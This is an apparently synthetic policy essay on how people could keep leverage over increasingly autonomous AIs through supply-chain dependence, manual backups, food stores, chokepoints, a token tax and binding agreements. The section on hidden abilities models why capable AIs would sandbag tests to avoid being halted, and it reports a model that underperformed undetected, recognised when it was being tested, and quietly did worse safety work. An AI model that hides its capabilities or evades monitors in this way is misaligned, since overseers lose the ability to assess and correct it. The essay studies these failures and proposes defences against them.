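People can prepare for a dispute with an AI-run society, unlike a dog, which can't put food aside in case its owner stops feeding it. The best time to prepare is while people still run most of the economy. Mohseni thinks the main use of leverage is to gain time. People would need that time to find ways to check whether AIs care about them and to hold AIs to their promises.

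### Counting the people AI still needs

Researchers measure what AI can do much more closely than whether it could manage without people. In 2026, for example, Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But this estimate doesn't show how long Anthropic's data centres would keep running without electricians.

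Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AIs use still requires people. Cotra's proposed map of the supply chain would help, especially if it also showed how long each link could run without people. An average across the links could hide the one that mattered most. If only the power lines still needed people, their repair crews could stop everything, but they could lose that leverage as soon as one robot learned to do their job.

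Trials would give better evidence than counting jobs. A chip factory could tell its staff to watch one production line for a week and step in only when something went wrong, then publish how often they had to. The factory would lose some chips, and it might not want competitors to see the results. A public record would also show AIs, and the companies that own them, which workers to replace next.

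AI research probably needs watching first, since people seem to be losing importance there fastest. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments and the public to be able to see how much of this research AI companies have automated. It would be a bad sign if a company stopped publishing this information just as its staff numbers began to fall.

### Manual controls and food stores

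In December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that handing decisions to AIs permanently disempowers people only if they lose every realistic way to take those decisions back. It adds that preparing for recovery begins before anything fails. For a power grid, that would mean keeping spare transformers, switches that work without software, and enough trained people to operate them.

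Skills disappear if nobody practises them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack GPS. Keeping up old skills means paying people to rehearse work they may never have to do. Even a backup with a good written plan has to be used to find out whether it works. A town could, for example, run its water pumps for a day without any AI to see whether the staff can manage.

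Food stores would let people hold out longer. At $250 a tonne, doubling the world's 947 million tonnes of stored cereals would cost nearly $240 billion, or about $29 a person, plus the cost of storage. But it would take 28 years if each year's surplus matched the 34 million tonnes forecast for 2026. People could build stores faster by feeding less grain to animals. A country can also act alone, as Switzerland does by requiring importers to hold three to four months' supply of staples such as wheat, rice and sugar.

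Many small food stockpiles would be harder for AIs to seize than a few large ones. Stockpiles would not replace lost farmland, though, so people would still need land of their own or a settlement with the AIs before the food ran out.

### Who should hold a chokepoint

A chokepoint gives leverage only to whoever controls it, so Mohseni wants people to judge plans for controlling AI through its computing partly by who would benefit. One response is to spread control more widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to spread power across more companies and countries.

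However, ten countries with their own chip industries could undercut one another, as North and South did. To keep the chokepoint, they would have to sell through one supplier they controlled together.

SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks around the world, is a partial example. The banks that use it also own it, and few of them could easily do without it. It cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian ones in 2022, both times because European law required it, so governments had the final say. Russia had begun building its own network in 2014, after Western politicians first suggested excluding it. AIs would probably also respond to a threat by looking for another supplier.

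Voting rules would also matter. If a board of ten countries needed every vote to cut off the AIs' chips, the AIs could block it by winning over one member. If six votes were enough, they would have to win over five. If any one country could act alone, the AIs would find it hard to prevent a cutoff, but any member could also threaten one for its own benefit.

### A tax on AI use

Governments now get much of their money from taxes on people's work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose partially replacing these with a token tax, a percentage surcharge on sales of tokens, the units of text that AI models process for customers. The money would go to the country where the customer was, so countries without AI companies would benefit too, and companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their data centres abroad.

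The tax would be difficult to collect. Only the AI company can see everything its model does, including reasoning hidden from customers, so the company could underreport tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that the firms renting out the computers check the reported number against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge for the average number of tokens such a model uses, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Researchers have not yet worked out how to do the first two. A company running a free model on its own computers could also escape the tax, unless governments kept a register of advanced chips.

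A tax on calculations would be easier to check than a tax on tokens. But if better software halved the calculations needed to write the code for a website, the tax on calculations would halve even though the AI still replaced as much human work, whereas a token tax would stay the same.

A token tax is less certain to keep governments dependent on the public. Irwin and colleagues expect states that rely on AI taxes to lose their incentive to look after citizens, so they want the tax in law before that happens. Taxing only final customers, as they propose, might help, because the government would earn more when ordinary people had money to spend. But a company that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would pay no tax on that work. If AIs eventually did most of their work for other AIs, the tax might raise very little.

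A government could pay the proceeds directly to citizens and then have to ask them for money through ordinary taxes. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Alaskans lost part of the payment even though they could vote. A constitutional right to it would have protected them better.

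Powerful countries might also object to the tax. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. They suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together, since a group would be harder to intimidate.

### Terms agreed while people can still refuse

AIs may not keep their earlier promises once they become stronger, so people would do better to agree binding terms before then. The terms should cover things that both sides can check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, as they could the tests it covered. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. Nobody outside a data centre can see whether it is training a better AI or answering users' questions. So an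 AI's promise to leave people certain farmland or power stations would be easier to check than a promise to improve slowly.

The Osage, a Native American nation in Oklahoma, show how valuable an early agreement can become. When the United States divided their reservation into private plots in 1906, the Osage kept joint ownership of the minerals beneath it. Oil made them some of the richest people in the world by the early 1920s. But the government put many of them under white guardians, who controlled their money, and dozens were murdered for their shares of the oil income. The agreement gave the Osage a fortune, but they also needed honest courts and police to protect them.

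People would want binding promises even from AIs that treat them fairly well. In one example of Mohseni's two-period model, when the AIs don't care about people at all, people halt AI development in 65% of the later situations he tried, even though a better deal for both sides was possible. When the AIs' care for people (α) is 0.8, people halt development in 86% of the situations, because they already have such good terms that they have more to lose by letting it continue. The problem disappears only when α reaches about 0.995.

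### Why AIs might hide what they can do

A rule that halts AI once it becomes too capable gives AI an incentive to hide its abilities. Similarly, if a school expelled every pupil who scored above 90, clever pupils would start getting answers wrong on purpose, including those who had never caused any trouble.

Mohseni proves that, under four conditions, all highly capable AIs hide their ability in every stable outcome where each kind of AI either always hides or never does. First, people can't tell from an AI's ability whether it cares about them. Second, people would halt an AI they knew was highly capable, because they expect to lose on average by letting such AIs continue. Third, highly capable AIs are rare enough that people let AIs that look weak continue. Fourth, an AI loses less by hiding than it can expect to gain by continuing, after allowing for the chance that a test exposes it.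 In these outcomes, people can't use tests to tell capable AIs from weak ones, and catching an AI hiding its ability is no evidence that it means harm, since capable AIs that care about people hide too.

Suppose continuing is worth 50 to a capable AI, hiding costs it 5, and tests catch 20% of those that hide. An AI that shows its ability gets 0, because people halt it. One that hides gets

0.8 × 50 − 5 = 35

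on average. Tests would have to catch more than 90% of hidden ability before honesty paid.

People are worse off when capable AIs hide their ability in tests. Suppose a weak AI is worth 10 to people, a capable one that cares about them is worth 20, and a capable one that doesn't is worth -100. If 30% of capable AIs don't care, a capable AI is worth -16 on average, so people would rather halt it. If a fifth of all AIs are capable, people would get an average of 8 per AI when tests reveal which ones are capable, but only 5.4 when capable AIs hide it. If more than about 44% were capable, people would do better to halt even AIs that look weak, and the proof would no longer apply.

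Current AIs have some of the skills they would need to hide their abilities. When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, though this finding did not concern bargaining.

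Mohseni recommends against basing a decision to halt on capability alone. If people let capable AIs continue when there was good evidence that those AIs cared, a caring AI would have a reason to show its ability. But this would require a test of care that an uncaring AI couldn't pass, and nobody has such a test yet.

People could also give AIs more to lose by hiding their abilities. An AI may lose customers if it does badly at paid work, but it may lose nothing by doing badly on a test. If an AI did much better at work than on tests, people would have reason to distrust the tests. Another option is to limit the number of chips used to develop AI, since people can count chips without relying on an AI's answers.

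### What a six-week halt achieved

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted to improve security and bring the model's behaviour closer to human intentions, and said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. WPXI reports that he called six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

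Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research and development continues.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence.

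| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Waiting 60 days before using each new model for research | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are very uncertain, but all are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the danger.

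Outsiders, including rivals that might have slowed down in return, also can't check the delay and have to take Anthropic's word for it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay.

Amodei also wants governments to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. This is better than a rule based on capability alone, because it would allow capable models that were safe enough. But a model that hid its ability might never trigger the rule, and companies might help hide it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could design a required risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for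 AI research, because that limit would not depend on a model's test results.

### What could go wrong with these measures

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so its filling stations need attendants. The attendants have jobs but little leverage, because drivers could take over as soon as the law changed. Similarly, if machines could already do the work in chip factories, a law requiring human workers there would preserve people's leverage only while people could enforce it.

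Keeping AIs truly dependent on people would mean not building some machines. For example, people would still climb power lines in storms because nobody had developed robots to do it, and everyone would pay more for electricity. The lost growth would also compound. If a rival economy started at the same size and grew 2% faster each year without these limits, it would be nearly 50% larger than the limited one after twenty years.

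Rivals might therefore abandon the limits. According to 80,000 Hours, no AI company wants to slow down first, and since 2025 OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Companies could agree to slow down together, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this could break American competition law, so they might need the government's help.

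A country that slowed its AI development wouldn't necessarily lose its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't build on American progress. It concludes that limiting American companies' computing would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. That would allow a modest slowdown, but not decades of deliberately keeping AI dependent on people.

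The people who control these measures could also use them against everyone else. A government that could switch off the AIs' data centres could also switch off services its opponents relied on. Even a food store gives power to whoever controls it. Companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors, and Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulator that concentrates power in a few firms.

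Food stores and manual controls seem the best place to start. They would also help in a storm or a cyberattack, and a town or country can build them without waiting for its rivals. Local control makes them harder to abuse.

### Warning signs

No single sign would prove that people had lost their leverage, but several together would be a reason to act quickly.

| Warning sign | What it would mean |
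|---|---|
| Robots take over the last job in the supply chain that only people could do | Strikes could soon lose most of their force |
| AIs do much better at paid work than on tests | The tests may be missing what the AIs can do |
| Staff can't run water or power by hand in a drill | People would lose more if the AIs cut them off |
| One company or government can close a chokepoint alone | Other people depend on how it treats them |
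| AI companies pay a growing share of a government's revenue | The government has less need of its citizens |
| AIs gain the power to change an agreement without people's consent | The agreement no longer protects people |
| Companies shorten or abandon halts when rivals continue | People may be unable to stop AI development when they need to |
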